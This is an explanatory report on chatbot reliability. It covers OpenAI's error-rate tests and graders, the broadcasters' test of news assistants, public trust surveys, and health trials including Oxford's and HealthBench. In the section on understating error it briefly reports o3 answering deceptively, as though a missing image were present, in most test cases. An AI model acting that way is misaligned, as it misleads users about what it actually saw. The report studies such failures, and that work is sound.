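| LongFact, concepts | 0.7% | 1.1% | 4.5% | 5.9% |
| LongFact, objects | 0.8% | 1.4% | 5.1% | 7.9% |
| FActScore | 1.0% | 3.7% | 5.7% | 24.2% |

Search cut errors in biographies to about a quarter but reduced them much less in explanations of concepts. Biographies are full of dates and places, which a model can't work out from a pattern but can easily look up.

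An outside test of citations, which like birthdays must be exactly right to be useful, supports this. According to Human Progress' *OpenAI's GPT-5 Hallucinates Less Than Previous Models Do*, the researcher Akari Asai found that GPT-5 without internet access got 39% of its citations wrong in literature reviews, though it fabricated or garbled only half as many as GPT-4o.

With search on, at most 1% of gpt-5-thinking's claims were wrong on LongFact and FActScore, compared with 4.5% on ordinary prompts. These two benchmarks were apparently easier than what people really ask, although benchmarks are usually criticized as unrealistically hard. They ask about notable people and broad concepts, which are well documented. The grading methods differed, so the size of the gap is uncertain.

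### How the grader works

OpenAI runs these tests on its own products and grades the answers with its own models, using o3 for LongFact and FActScore. The grader first lists every factual claim in an answer that is relevant to the prompt, then checks the claims on the web in batches of ten and marks each as true, false or unsure. One of the models graded was o3 itself, but any leniency towards its own answers can't have been large, since they still scored far worse than gpt-5-thinking's.

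A more serious problem is that a grader's own mistakes matter more as the errors it is looking for become rarer. Suppose a grader catches 90% of wrong claims but also marks 2% of right claims as wrong. (These numbers are invented too.) If 3% of claims are really wrong, it reports

0.90 × 3% + 0.02 × 97% ≈ 4.6%

If the true error rate falls to 1%, the grader reports a rate of about 2.9%, and most of the errors it flags are now false alarms. The true rate has fallen by two thirds, while the reported rate has fallen by little more than a third.

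OpenAI's figures are also hard to compare from one release to the next. In the system card for GPT-5.2, released in December 2025, OpenAI again graded answers to prompts representative of ChatGPT conversations. AIgazine gives the results from that card:

| Model | Claims wrong | Answers with a major error |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 Thinking | 1.1% | 7.3% |
| GPT-5.1 Thinking | 1.5% | 8.8% |
| GPT-5.2 Thinking | 0.8% | 5.8% |

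In August, OpenAI had reported error rates of 4.5% per claim and 4.8% per answer for GPT-5 Thinking. In the later results, the rate per claim had apparently fallen by three quarters while the rate per answer had risen by half. A change in the model is unlikely to explain both, so the prompts, the grader or the way of dividing answers into claims had probably changed. The rates are therefore useful mainly for comparisons within one set of results.

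According to the blog post *GPT‑5.2* (2025), Mashable reported a third figure for GPT-5.2, a hallucination rate of 10.9%, compared with 12.7% for GPT-5.1 and 16.8% for GPT-5. It also reported a lower rate for GPT-5.2 when the model could browse the web. By Mashable's figures GPT-5.1 was more reliable than GPT-5, but by AIgazine's it was less reliable. A reader could have seen error rates of 0.8%, 5.8% and 10.9% for GPT-5.2, all from the same company's documents.

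OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5.2* reports that the model gave 30% fewer answers with errors than GPT-5.1 on a set of ChatGPT queries, with web search on and reasoning effort at its maximum. In the system card, the company described the new model as performing as well as its predecessors or slightly better.

### What OpenAI measured in 2026

In 2026 OpenAI put more weight on prompts chosen for difficulty or importance. The *GPT-5.5 Instant System Card* (2026) uses three sets: fact-heavy conversations, conversations in which users had flagged an error, and hard medical, legal and financial questions. The Verge (2026) reported that, according to OpenAI, the model made 52.5% fewer hallucinated claims than GPT-5.3 Instant on the medical, legal and financial set, and 37.3% fewer inaccurate claims on the flagged conversations. However, OpenAI warns that the error rates don't show how often errors occur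 in normal use.

Two later OpenAI system cards also rely on flagged conversations. The *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol makes slightly fewer errors on them than GPT-5.5, and the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra makes substantially fewer than GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI expects error rates on these conversations to be much higher than in ordinary use.

Flagged conversations are useful for checking whether a new model repeats old mistakes. But they contain only mistakes that somebody noticed, and Steyvers and colleagues found that people are poor at spotting wrong answers. The set therefore overstates how often ChatGPT is wrong and probably leaves out its most convincing errors.

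For GPT-5.6, OpenAI also tried a method based on representative past ChatGPT conversations. It replaced the last reply in each with one from the new model, then used another model to check for misbehaviour. OpenAI reports a very low rate of fabricated facts, but adds that the judging model is less precise for that category. The method also covers a narrower problem than hallucination, because it judges misbehaviour from the model's reasoning. A false date might not count as fabricated if it is taken as true in that reasoning. The results therefore don't replace the 2025 error rates, which were flawed but covered every kind of factual mistake.

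### Why benchmarks can overstate everyday error

A benchmark that favours hard questions, as SimpleQA does, can overstate how often chatbots make mistakes in everyday use. Choosing questions this way may also be unfair to particular models. SimpleQA's writers mostly used versions of GPT-4 to find hard questions, which may have made the test harder for GPT-4o than for a rival with different gaps in its knowledge.

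ChatGPT has web search on by default, so a test without search measures its performance under conditions that most of its users never encounter. Such a test is relevant to many products that other companies build on OpenAI's models, since OpenAI notes that many requests from developers don't use search.

### Why benchmarks can understate everyday error

People often ask chatbots questions that are unclear, incomplete or unanswerable, unlike most benchmark questions. OpenAI tested gpt-5-thinking and o3 on AbstentionBench, which contains questions that lack necessary details, are badly formed or have no answer. Of the questions that called for abstention, gpt-5-thinking abstained on 53% and o3 on 44%. Every SimpleQA question has an answer, so that benchmark can't measure this failure to abstain.

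OpenAI also tested the models on questions about images with the images removed, as happens when a user forgets to attach a file. Graders classed o3's responses as deceptive in 87% of cases, for example when it answered as though the image were there. For gpt-5-thinking, the figure was 9%. SimpleQA recorded a much smaller improvement between the same two models, so benchmarks that leave out awkward requests can miss improvements as well as errors.

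Most factual benchmarks also test models with one question per conversation. In a longer conversation, a mistake in the second reply can become the basis for the tenth, especially as models tend to stick to answers they have already given. OpenAI simulates long conversations in its mental health tests because some problems appear only in long conversations, but those tests don't count factual errors. These results therefore don't show how much factual accuracy declines as a conversation goes on.

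TruthfulQA and SimpleQA are also in English, so their error rates may not apply to questions in other languages. Chatterji and colleagues found that ChatGPT use was growing faster in low- and middle-income countries than elsewhere. If models make more mistakes in the languages spoken there, the people who trust AI most in the Melbourne–KPMG survey may be getting some of its least accurate answers.

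Benchmarks don't account for how people use chatbots. In an Oxford trial, laypeople using a chatbot identified medical conditions much less often than the chatbot did alone. Grading replies to real prompts doesn't solve this problem, because users may leave out important information. If someone with chest pain doesn't mention it, the reply can be accurate about everything in the prompt and still be dangerous.

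Real prompts include vague wording, other languages and false assumptions in roughly the proportions found in everyday use. That makes OpenAI's 2025 results a better estimate of everyday error than any benchmark score, even though the company controls the prompts and the grading. Outsiders can't randomly sample ChatGPT's conversations. They could grade answers to the prompts in WildChat, but the people who agreed to share those conversations may not be typical users.

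Benchmarks are more reliable for comparing models than for estimating how often users encounter errors. Of the four OpenAI models, gpt-5-thinking was the best on both SimpleQA and ordinary prompts. But o3 and gpt-5-main switched order between the two, which suggests that a small lead on a benchmark is weak evidence of a lead in ordinary use.

### Writing and advice

A birthday poem or a politer version of an email contains few factual claims for a grader to check. If ordinary prompts include many such requests, answers with nothing to check count as free of error, even when they are badly written, and lower the error rate per answer. Edited or translated text can still contain real errors. A translation that drops a "not" reverses the meaning, and only someone who reads both languages will notice.

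Developers often grade chatbots' advice with a rubric, a list of things a good answer should include or avoid. OpenAI's HealthBench scores answers to health questions this way. The score isn't an error rate, since an answer can lose points for leaving out something useful without containing anything false.

Rubrics also favour long answers, which have more chances to satisfy the list. OpenAI now adjusts for this by deducting about three points from a HealthBench score for every 500 characters beyond 2,000, and the adjustment can change the ranking:

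| Model | Average length in characters | Score before adjustment | Score after adjustment |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 2,904 | 63.1 | 57.7 |
| GPT-5.1 | 4,222 | 64.2 | 50.9 |

GPT-5.1 is slightly ahead before the adjustment and well behind after it. Whether it gives better health advice depends on how much a reader minds answers that are nearly 50% longer, which can't be determined from an answer key.

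Users' reactions are another possible measure of reliability. Chatterji and colleagues had GPT-5 judge users' satisfaction from the conversation, including up to two messages after the reply. Requests for information or advice scored higher than requests to produce something, both on this measure and in direct feedback from users. But users can spot a clumsy draft letter more easily than a wrong date, and a user who thanks ChatGPT for a wrong date counts as satisfied.

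### What a low average can hide

An error rate counts every error equally, or at best separates major errors from minor ones. Suppose two chatbots each get 30 of 1,000 answers wrong. One makes all its mistakes about films, while the other makes 27 about films and three about drug doses. Both have an error rate of 3%, but the second is far more dangerous. OpenAI's separate set of medical, legal and financial prompts is a sensible response to this problem, although a relative improvement of 52.5% doesn't show how many answers are still wrong.

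Even a low error rate produces many errors at ChatGPT's scale. In June 2025, people sent it about 2.6 billion messages a day. If 1% of the replies had contained a serious mistake, there would have been about 26 million faulty replies a day.

The average is also a poor guide to when checking is worthwhile. Suppose a check takes two minutes and always finds the error if there is one. It saves time on average when

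error rate × time lost to an undetected error > 2 minutes

If the user with the invented mix of requests knew only the overall error rate of 12%, they would check an answer whenever a mistake would lose them more than about 17 minutes. The right threshold is 100 minutes for rewording a text, where errors are rare, and only five minutes for obscure facts. The user would therefore waste time checking reworded emails and too often accept answers about obscure facts, which are the most likely to be wrong.

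## News: audience trust and the broadcasters' test of four assistants

News is harder for a chatbot than most subjects because the facts are newer than the text its model learned from. The chatbot has to search the web for recent reports, choose among them and identify any that are out of date. News is also one of the less popular uses. In Pew's 2026 survey, only 27% of American chatbot users had got news from one, far fewer than had searched for information. People may use chatbots less for news because they have noticed errors, which would mean that reliability influences how they use them, or because they have other sources.

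### How the broadcasters ran the test

In February 2025 the BBC published a test of ChatGPT, Gemini, Microsoft's Copilot and Perplexity, a chatbot built around web search. More than half of their answers about the news had significant problems. The BBC and the European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an alliance of public service broadcasters to which the BBC belongs, then ran a larger test with 22 broadcasters in 18 countries, working in 14 languages. They published the results in the EBU's *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025).

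The team chose 30 questions from real audience searches, such as "Who is the Pope?" and "How did Trump calculate the tariffs?" Between 24 May and 10 June 2025, each broadcaster put them to the free version of each chatbot, starting a new conversation every time. Finland's Yle did this in both Finnish and Swedish, bringing the total to 23 sets of answers, or 2,760 possible answers. After the team removed refusals, failed attempts and ungraded answers, 2,709 remained. Some broadcasters also asked their own questions, which raised the total to just over 3,000 answers, but the main results use only the shared questions.

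In all, 271 journalists graded the answers. For each criterion, they could choose "no issues", "some issues", "significant issues" or "don't know".

| Criterion | What the journalists judged | Answers with a significant issue |
|---|---|---|
| Sourcing | Whether the sources given support the claims | 31% |
| Accuracy | Whether the facts are right and direct quotes match their source | 20% |
| Context | Whether a non-expert could understand the subject from the answer | 14% |
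| Opinion and fact | Whether the answer makes clear which is which | 6% |
| Editorialising | Whether the answer attributes opinions to the broadcaster that it didn't express | 6% of answers that used its content |
| Any of these | | 45% |

Significant issues affected 45% of answers, while 36% had only lesser issues and 19% had none. Gemini produced more than half of the significant sourcing problems, and without it the share of answers with significant issues would be about 34%. The chatbots refused to answer only 17 of 3,113 questions.

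### Why a significant issue isn't always a false answer

When Yle asked ChatGPT in Swedish who the Pope was, it named Francis, who had died the month before, instead of his successor, Leo XIV. It correctly said that Francis was elected in March 2013 and was the first Jesuit and first Latin American pope. But it cited the Wikipedia page about Yle as its source, so the answer failed on sourcing as well as accuracy. Copilot made the same mistake in Dutch, even though its answer said that Francis had died on 21 April.

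Of all the answers, 45% had a significant problem of some kind. Accuracy was a significant problem in 20%, and the other 25% had significant problems only with sourcing, context or the handling of opinion. An answer with no links counted as having a significant sourcing problem, so a chatbot could correctly say that three countries would host the 2026 World Cup and still be counted in the 45%.

Accounts of the result stopped distinguishing between an issue and a misrepresentation. A missing link is a fault because it leaves the reader unable to check the answer, but it doesn't misrepresent anything. The EBU's press release, *Largest study of its kind shows AI assistants misrepresent news content* (2025), nevertheless says in its headline that assistants misrepresent news "45% of the time". A BBC audience study published the same month replaced "issue" with "error".

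The 20% figure is closer to a rate of false answers, but it includes misquotation. The rate for factual errors alone is 17%, or 464 of the 2,709 answers. Another 31% contained minor inaccuracies that wouldn't materially mislead a reader, and the journalists judged half of the answers completely accurate.

The journalists could be strict about what counted as a material error. In reply to one of the BBC's own questions, ChatGPT wrote that police had reopened a murder investigation after a court cleared the man convicted of the murder. According to the BBC's article, the new investigation began while the appeal was still under way. The BBC's grader called this "materially inaccurate and materially unfair to Merseyside Police". The order of the two events would matter to an editor handling a complaint, but hardly to most readers.

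The results also varied widely by question. Excluding sourcing problems, 48% of answers to "Is Trump starting a trade war?" and 47% of answers about the death toll of the Myanmar earthquake had a significant issue, compared with 9% of answers about the number of World Cup hosts. Someone who asks mainly about settled facts would see far fewer problems than someone following a disaster.

### The change since the first BBC test

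Only the BBC took part in both rounds, so any improvement in the chatbots can be judged only from the answers it reviewed. The share with a significant issue fell from 51% of 362 answers, generated in December 2024, to 37% of 237 answers about six months later. Chance alone is unlikely to explain a fall that large.

The chatbots improved most clearly in how they handled opinion and context. The share of answers that presented opinion as fact fell from 12% to 3%, and the share that lacked context fell from 22% to 13%. Significant problems with accuracy fell only from 31% to 25%, a drop that could be due to chance in samples of this size.

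The BBC tested paid versions of some of the chatbots in the first round and free versions in the second, which may hide part of the improvement between rounds. But in the second round the broadcasters had to fix their questions further in advance, so fewer concerned breaking stories, which may exaggerate the improvement.

### Publishers as graders

The broadcasters were grading products that compete with them for audiences. In its report, the EBU complains that chatbots take traffic from publishers and asks for publishers to have more control over how AI companies use their work. The EBU's members were also pressing regulators to act. City AM's *BBC left out of ChatGPT AI news sources* reports that the BBC had threatened Perplexity with legal action for using its journalism without permission. A high error rate would help the broadcasters in all of these disputes.

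The EBU hid the chatbots' names from the graders and gave them written and video briefings, with examples of the difference between "some" and "significant" issues. It told them to judge each answer by the facts on the day the chatbot gave it. Project teams at each broadcaster then checked that the evidence supported every significant issue, and the central team checked again. Because reviewers started from the flagged issues, they were more likely to remove false alarms than to find errors the graders had missed, so this step probably lowered the final figure.

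Hiding the chatbots' names could prevent favouritism between them, but the journalists still knew that every answer came from AI. They didn't grade any answers written by people, so the test can't show how many of the broadcasters' own summaries would have passed. The EBU accepts that all media organisations occasionally make such errors.

The wording of the prompts may also have affected the results. Each began with an instruction such as "Use Yle sources where possible", which few ordinary users would write. The EBU didn't penalise chatbots for using other sources, but the instruction may have encouraged them to credit a broadcaster whose article they hadn't found. In 15% of answers, the chatbot named the broadcaster as its source without linking to anything. On the other hand, broadcasters that normally block AI companies from reading their sites lifted the blocks for the test, so the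 chatbots had better access to these broadcasters' reports than in everyday use.

The free ChatGPT that the broadcasters tested ran on GPT-4o, and 20% of its answers had a significant problem with factual accuracy. That is nearly the same as the 20.6% with a major error in OpenAI's own test on ordinary prompts. The prompts and definitions differ, so the close match is partly luck. Still, it is some reassurance that the journalists who graded the answers, and had a reason to be harsh, did not overcount serious errors, because OpenAI had every reason to be lenient.

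### Tests in 2026

In October 2025 the EBU said it was looking for ways to continue the research on a rolling basis. In July 2026 it was still citing the 2025 results in its campaign for AI regulation, according to Advanced Television's *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* (2026).

Polskie Badania Czytelnictwa, a Polish company that researches press readership, has repeated the test on a smaller scale. It put 60 queries to each of three chatbots, leaving out Copilot, and presented the results in January 2026. Markowska (2026), in *Jak sztuczna inteligencja przeinacza wiadomości. Analiza PBC*, reports that 46% of answers had a significant issue, 27% had one with sourcing and 19% had one with accuracy. These figures are close to the EBU's partly by coincidence, because the Polish test also covered the subjects of specialist magazines and luxury women's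 magazines, where the rates of significant issues were 60% and 67%. The rate was 33% for the subjects of national daily newspapers, which are the closest to the EBU's questions. The company works closely with the press, so the objection about publishers applies to its test too.

In a more independent test, the academics Suzgun, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries*, put 2,100 multiple-choice questions to six chatbots over two weeks in February 2026. They wrote the questions daily from that day's BBC reports in six regional services. The best chatbots got about 95% right, and accuracy across all six was 88%. Without a list of options to choose from, the chatbots' accuracy fell by 11–13% according to the paper's abstract, or 16–17% according to Stanford HAI's *Reading Today’s Headlines Through AI* (2026), an article by two of the researchers.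 That would leave even the best chatbots wrong on roughly a fifth of open questions about exact details.

Stanford HAI attributes 39% of the wrong answers to the chatbot failing to find a relevant report, and another 33% to it answering from a different report on the same subject. When it found the right report, it almost always gave the right answer. One question was what share of the world's merchant sailors are Indian. The BBC's Hindi service had reported 7%, but the chatbot found an English-language industry site that gave 10–12%, and answered 10%. The researchers marked this wrong because it didn't match the BBC, although the other source may have counted differently. Accuracy in Hindi was 79%, compared with about 90% in the other five services.

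The chatbots did much worse when a question contained a small falsehood. Accuracy on such questions ranged from 70% for Grok 4 to 19% for GPT-5. People who half remember a story are likely to ask them, so the scores on well-formed questions are a best case.

Later tests in 2026 gave mixed results. Bloomberg Government's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026) reports on a study by Forum AI, which found a factual error in nearly 36% of four chatbots' answers about elections. The share of answers that failed rose to 90% when bias and poor choice of sources were also counted, so that figure, like the EBU's 45%, isn't a rate of false answers. By contrast, NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026) found that chatbots did surprisingly well with false stories spread by China, Iran and Russia. NPR had also been one of the graders in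 the EBU's test.

The British fact-checking organisation Full Fact asked five chatbots the same 22 questions every day for ten weeks from mid-July 2026. According to TRT Haber's *Beş yapay zeka sohbet botu doğruluk testine tabi tutuldu*, they were usually right and resisted well-established false claims. But on 15 September the Chinese chatbot DeepSeek still named Keir Starmer as Britain's prime minister, although Andy Burnham had taken over in July. This was the same kind of mistake as the one about the Pope more than a year earlier. Full Fact found that out-of-date answers came in the same confident tone as correct ones.

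### What audiences believed

In May 2025, as the broadcasters were starting their test, the polling company Ipsos surveyed 2,000 British people aged 16 to 75 for the BBC. *Audience Use and Perceptions of AI Assistants for News* (BBC and Ipsos, 2025) reports that just over a third of them, and half of those under 35, trusted AI to produce accurate summaries of information. The foreword to the EBU's report gives the same result but says these people "completely trust" AI, which is stronger than Ipsos's wording.

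Ipsos also ran an experiment in which it showed every participant an AI news summary containing a real error, but told only half of them that journalists had checked the summary and found errors. Being told this raised the share who instinctively disagreed with the statement "I trust Gen AI to summarise news for me" by 11 percentage points, and 45% said they would be less likely to ask AI about the news in future. Stated trust therefore responds to evidence about reliability, at least for the length of a survey. But participants needed to be told about the errors. While 64% instinctively agreed that it is important to watch for errors in AI content, only 38% said they would question an AI summary.

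Many Americans who get news from chatbots have trouble telling what is true. Pew Research Center's *Relatively few Americans are getting news from AI chatbots like ChatGPT* reports an August 2025 survey of 5,153 adults. Only 9% got news from chatbots often or sometimes, another 16% did so rarely, and 75% never did. Among those who got any news from chatbots, a third found it difficult to tell what was true, 24% found it easy and 42% weren't sure.

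About half of these users said they at least sometimes saw news from chatbots that they thought was inaccurate, while 22% said this happened rarely or never. If a fifth of answers have a significant accuracy problem, as in the EBU's test, someone who asks ten questions has an 89% chance of getting at least one such answer (1 − 0.8^10). Some of the 22% had probably asked too few questions, or questions that were too easy, to encounter an error, and others must have seen one without recognising it. Among users under 30, 59% at least sometimes saw news they thought was inaccurate, compared with 36% of those aged 65 and over. Yet adults under 50 were twice as likely as older people to get news from chatbots at least sometimes, so noticing errors doesn't seem to stop many of them from using chatbots for news.

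The widest survey is the Digital News Report of the Reuters Institute, a research centre at Oxford. For the 2026 edition, the institute questioned almost 100,000 people online in 48 markets. Its chapter *Emerging uses of AI chatbots for news* (2026) found that weekly use of chatbots for news had risen from 7% to 10% in a year, though only 1% called them their main source. Overall, 20% of respondents trusted news from chatbots (44% of users and 17% of non-users), while 37% trusted most news most of the time.

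Across the 27 markets surveyed, 9% of respondents used chatbots for news and 4% said they always or often click through from a chatbot to the original source, so somewhere between two fifths and a half of users say they do this. The Decoder's *More people get news from AI chatbots, but trust remains low* summarised the 4% as "Almost nobody clicks through", but that figure is a share of all respondents, most of whom didn't use chatbots for news. People may well exaggerate how often they click through, and a click helps less when the source doesn't support the answer.

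### Judgement or habit

The case for judgement rests on the link between trust and use. The Decoder reports, from a Reuters Institute chart, that differences in trust account for 81% of the variation between countries in how many people use chatbots for news. Britain is near the bottom on both. Press Gazette reports that 4% of British people use chatbots for news each week and 6% trust them for it. The Reuters Institute thinks trust matters more for chatbots than for social media because people choose to ask a chatbot for news, whereas on social media they come across it by accident.

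But low trust can explain only a small part of why so few people use chatbots for news. The Reuters Institute's percentages imply roughly these numbers per 1,000 people.

| | Trust chatbot news | Don't express trust | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Get news from chatbots weekly | 44 | 56 | 100 |
| Don't | 153 | 747 | 900 |
| Total | 197 | 803 | 1,000 |

Of the 197 people who trust chatbot news, 153 don't use it weekly. The remaining 22% or so do, compared with 7% of everyone else. If distrust alone explained that difference and everyone came to trust chatbot news, weekly use would rise from 10% to about 22%, and nearly four fifths of people would still not use it weekly.

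The pattern of use also suggests that people don't choose chatbots for news by judging their accuracy. Among the heaviest news consumers, who should be the best at spotting mistakes, 18% use chatbots for news, compared with 7% of people who get news once a day. Heavy consumers probably use more of every source, but the errors evidently don't drive them away. The most common reasons for using chatbots for news were wanting more depth or explanation (42%) and speed (39%). These are reasons to use a chatbot alongside newspapers and broadcasters, and few people have replaced those sources with chatbots.

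Surveys differ on how few people use chatbots for news. *One in five Brits using AI to keep up with news*, from the British communications regulator Ofcom, reports that 21% of adults had used an AI app or service for news in the past month, while the Reuters Institute's weekly figure is 4%. A month-long period includes more occasional users, and the surveys asked different questions. But if many people occasionally ask a chatbot about the news, they can't have ruled it out as unreliable.

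Reliability also can't easily explain why people ask chatbots for other information much more readily than for news, since GPT-4o made serious errors about as often on ordinary prompts as on the broadcasters' questions. Caution about news was justified in 2025, and still is for breaking stories, but most people who didn't use chatbots for news had never tested their answers. They already got news from a bulletin, a website or a social media feed without having to ask a question, and habit better explains why they kept doing so.

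## Health: what users believe and how well they do with a chatbot's help

People who choose what to ask chatbots by how accurate they think the answers are should be careful with health questions, because a wrong answer about a symptom such as chest pain can do serious harm. Pew Research Center's *Users of social media and AI chatbots for health information* (2026) reports an October 2025 survey of 5,111 American adults, 22% of whom got health information from chatbots at least sometimes. Pew asked respondents who got health information from chatbots or social media, even rarely, what they thought of it.

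| Rating of the health information | From chatbots | From social media |
|---|---|---|
| Extremely or very convenient to get | 48% | 40% |
| Extremely or very easy to understand | 41% | 30% |
| Extremely or very personalised | 23% | 11% |
| Extremely or very accurate | 18% | 7% |
| Not too or not at all accurate | 23% | 47% |

Among people who get health information from health care providers, 65% rate it as highly accurate, and 48% of those who use major health websites say the same of those sites. Chatbot users evidently know of more accurate sources, and many use chatbots anyway. About 59% of chatbot users chose neither end of the scale, and most of them presumably think the information is somewhat accurate, so the 18% figure for chatbots doesn't mean that the rest think the answers are wrong.

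Of people who often get health information from chatbots, 45% call it highly accurate, compared with 13% of less frequent users. The same pattern appears for social media, where 24% of frequent users and 3% of others say this. Frequent users seem to think well of whichever source they use, so their higher rating of chatbots is weak evidence that experience has shown them the answers are good.

### Why polls of health users disagree

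Two other polls from the same winter asked users about trust. *Americans Turning to AI to Supplement Healthcare Visits* (Raynes and Maese) reports a survey of more than 5,500 adults by Gallup and West Health, a group of American health nonprofits. KFF, an American health policy research organisation, polled 1,343 adults (KFF, 2026).

| Poll | Dates | Users asked | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pew | October 2025 | Anyone who gets health information from chatbots | 18% call it highly accurate |
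| West Health–Gallup | October–December 2025 | Used AI for health in the past 30 days | 33% trust it, including 4% who strongly trust it |
| KFF | February–March 2026 | Used AI for physical health in the past year | 69% trust it "a great deal" or "a fair amount" |

The gap between the polls seems to come from the answers they offered, since opinion can't have changed this much in a few months. In the West Health–Gallup survey, 33% trusted the information, 33% chose a neutral answer and 34% distrusted it. If most of the neutral group would have said "a fair amount" to KFF, the two polls nearly agree, because trust in the West Health–Gallup survey would rise to as much as 66%. Pew's result is lower because it counts only people who rated the information at least "very accurate". Most people who use chatbots for health information seem to trust them moderately, and few trust them strongly.

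In the KFF poll, only 18% of people who hadn't used AI for physical health trusted it for health information. That is 51 points lower than among users, a much wider gap than the one roughly estimated for AI in general from the Melbourne–KPMG survey. Distrust may therefore deter more people from asking about health than from asking about other things. Users may also have gained trust through use, and one poll can't distinguish between these explanations.

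### Growth, and the reasons people give

The use of AI for health information has grown quickly. In a poll of 2,480 adults in May 2026, KFF found that 29% used it this way at least monthly, up from 17% in June 2024. NORC, a research organisation at the University of Chicago, reported in *AI Changing How Americans Access Health Information* that about a quarter of adults had used AI for this purpose. Its follow-up, *One Year Later, Use of AI for Health Information Jumps*, found the biggest increases among first-time users and adults aged 45 and over.

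Estimates of how many people use chatbots for health depend on the question. In February 2026, Pew asked chatbot users whether they ever used one for medical advice, and 42% said yes, or about 21% of all adults. In June 2026, Pew instead asked about eight specific health-related reasons for using a chatbot. *From Diagnoses to Treatments, Why Americans Use AI Chatbots for Health* (Kikuchi, Pasquini and Yam, 2026) reports that 34% of 3,488 adults used one for at least one of these reasons. Some of the difference may be growth in use, but someone who asks a chatbot to explain a blood test may not think of that as medical advice.

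The most common of the eight reasons was getting health information quickly, which 28% of adults gave, or about four fifths of those who use chatbots for health. Of all adults, 22% said they used chatbots because they are cheap or free, and 18% used them for things they were uncomfortable talking about. Pew Research Center found that half of chatbot users had used one to try to work out what was causing symptoms, and 29% had used one to help decide whether to see a doctor or other provider.

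KFF's March poll is more useful for separating convenience from reliability, because it asked how much each reason mattered.

| Reason for using AI for health | Major reason |
|---|---|
| Wanted quick or immediate information or support | 65% |
| Wanted information before deciding whether to see a provider | 41% |
| Felt more comfortable looking things up privately | 36% |
| Couldn't afford to see a provider | 19% |
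| Had no regular provider or couldn't get an appointment | 18% |
| Thought it as reliable as what a provider would say | 18% |

Respondents cited speed as a major reason more than three times as often as reliability, though another 47% called reliability a minor reason. The comparison with a provider also sets a high standard, and many users probably want an answer that is good enough for now. In Pew's June survey, 48% called the information somewhat helpful and 47% called it extremely or very helpful.

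Some people use chatbots for health questions because they have no regular healthcare provider or can't get an appointment. Among people who use chatbots for health, 38% of those under 30 told KFF this was a major reason, compared with 6% of those aged 50 and over.

Most people use chatbots alongside medical care, but some act on the answer alone. KFF found that 58% of those who asked about physical health later consulted a doctor or other provider. In the West Health–Gallup survey, 14% of recent users said that AI information had led them to skip a visit in the past 30 days. Raynes and Maese project this to 14 million adults, but only 25% of adults in the same survey had ever used AI for health, and 14% of that group would be about nine million. Some of the skipped visits may have been unnecessary, and the poll can't show how many people stayed at home with something serious.

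### The Oxford trial

*Clinical knowledge in LLMs does not translate to human interactions* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2025) tested how well people do with a chatbot's help, using ten medical scenarios written by doctors. In one, a 20-year-old student gets a severe headache on a night out. The text includes an important sign, that looking down is painful, and two distractions, that he drinks regularly and has just finished stressful exams.

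The researchers randomly assigned 1,298 people in Britain to four groups. One group used GPT-4o, one used Meta's Llama 3, and one used Command R+, from the Canadian company Cohere. The fourth, the control group, could use any source they would normally turn to at home, such as a search engine. Participants then named the conditions the person might have and chose one of five levels of care, from self-care at home to calling an ambulance. A condition counted as correct if it was on a list drawn up by doctors.

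The researchers also gave the scenarios directly to the models, with no participant in between.

| | Identified a relevant condition | Chose the right level of care |
|---|---|---|
| Models alone, on average | 94.9% | 56.3% |
| People using a model | at most 34.5% | at most 44.2% |
| Control group | 47.0% | about the same as people using a model |

People who used a model did much worse than the model alone, and were less likely to identify a relevant condition than people who used their ordinary sources. They were also no better at choosing the level of care, which is the decision that matters most to a patient. Someone with a brain haemorrhage needs an ambulance whether or not they know what is wrong.

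### Where the conversations failed

GPT-4o named a relevant condition 94.7% of the time when given the full scenario, but only 65.7% of the time in its conversations with participants, a drop of 29 points. At most 34.5% of those participants' final answers included a relevant condition, a further drop of at least 31 points that occurred after GPT-4o had suggested one.

Incomplete descriptions explain much of the first loss. One participant, whose scenario was about gallstones, told Command R+ about severe stomach pains that lasted up to an hour and seemed to follow takeaway meals, but didn't say where the pain was. The model suggested indigestion, and the participant gave that as the answer. A doctor would have asked where it hurt. Patients don't know which details matter, so a medical adviser has to ask about them, and an exam question that supplies every detail can't test this skill.

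The second loss is harder to attribute to the participant's description. The models typically suggested more than one possible condition, and only about a third of their suggestions were relevant. Participants had little basis for choosing among them. As in the experiments of Steyvers and colleagues, a fluent explanation did not help people judge which answer to believe.

Bean and colleagues also had a language model play the patient, a cheap substitute for human volunteers that developers often use. These simulated patients identified a relevant condition in about 61% of cases, far more often than the real participants. A developer who tested only with simulated patients would have missed most of the problem.

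The trial also has limits. The participants weren't ill, and someone in real pain might describe it more fully or ask more questions, but might also panic. The scenarios were set in Britain, and the care options included its free health service. None of the groups consulted a doctor, so the trial compares chatbots with what people do on their own, not with medical care.

### What HealthBench grades

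OpenAI released HealthBench in 2025 to test models on health conversations instead of exam questions. Ravichandran, Kumar and colleagues (2025), in *OpenAI's HealthBench in Action*, describe how it works. Their company, Synduct, used it to test its own medical assistant. HealthBench has 5,000 conversations, each ending with a message that the model must answer. Some of the users in them are patients and others are health professionals. Doctors wrote a separate rubric for each conversation, with criteria worth between −10 and +10 points. The score is

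score = points for all criteria met ÷ total of the positive points available

and any negative result counts as zero. In one conversation, a professional describes a patient with haemophilia, a disorder that prevents normal clotting, whose joint bleed won't stop and whose blood pressure is falling. The rubric includes these criteria:

| Criterion | Points | Synduct's assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Says to call for help in the first two sentences | +10 | 0 |
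| Fails to direct the user to emergency help | −10 | −10 |
| Mentions giving fluids | +7 | +7 |
| Recommends factor replacement, the missing clotting protein, with a specific dose | +8 | 0 |

The total is −3 out of a possible 25, so the score is zero. The answer would have scored 17 out of 25, or 68%, if it had opened with an instruction to call for help and otherwise given the same facts.

Doctors can't read every answer, so a language model, GPT-4.1, marks whether each answer meets each criterion. *Health-SCORE* (2026) reports that OpenAI checked more than 60,000 of these marks. The benchmark has seven themes, including emergencies and answering under uncertainty. In five of the seven, GPT-4.1 agreed with doctors at least as well as the average doctor did.

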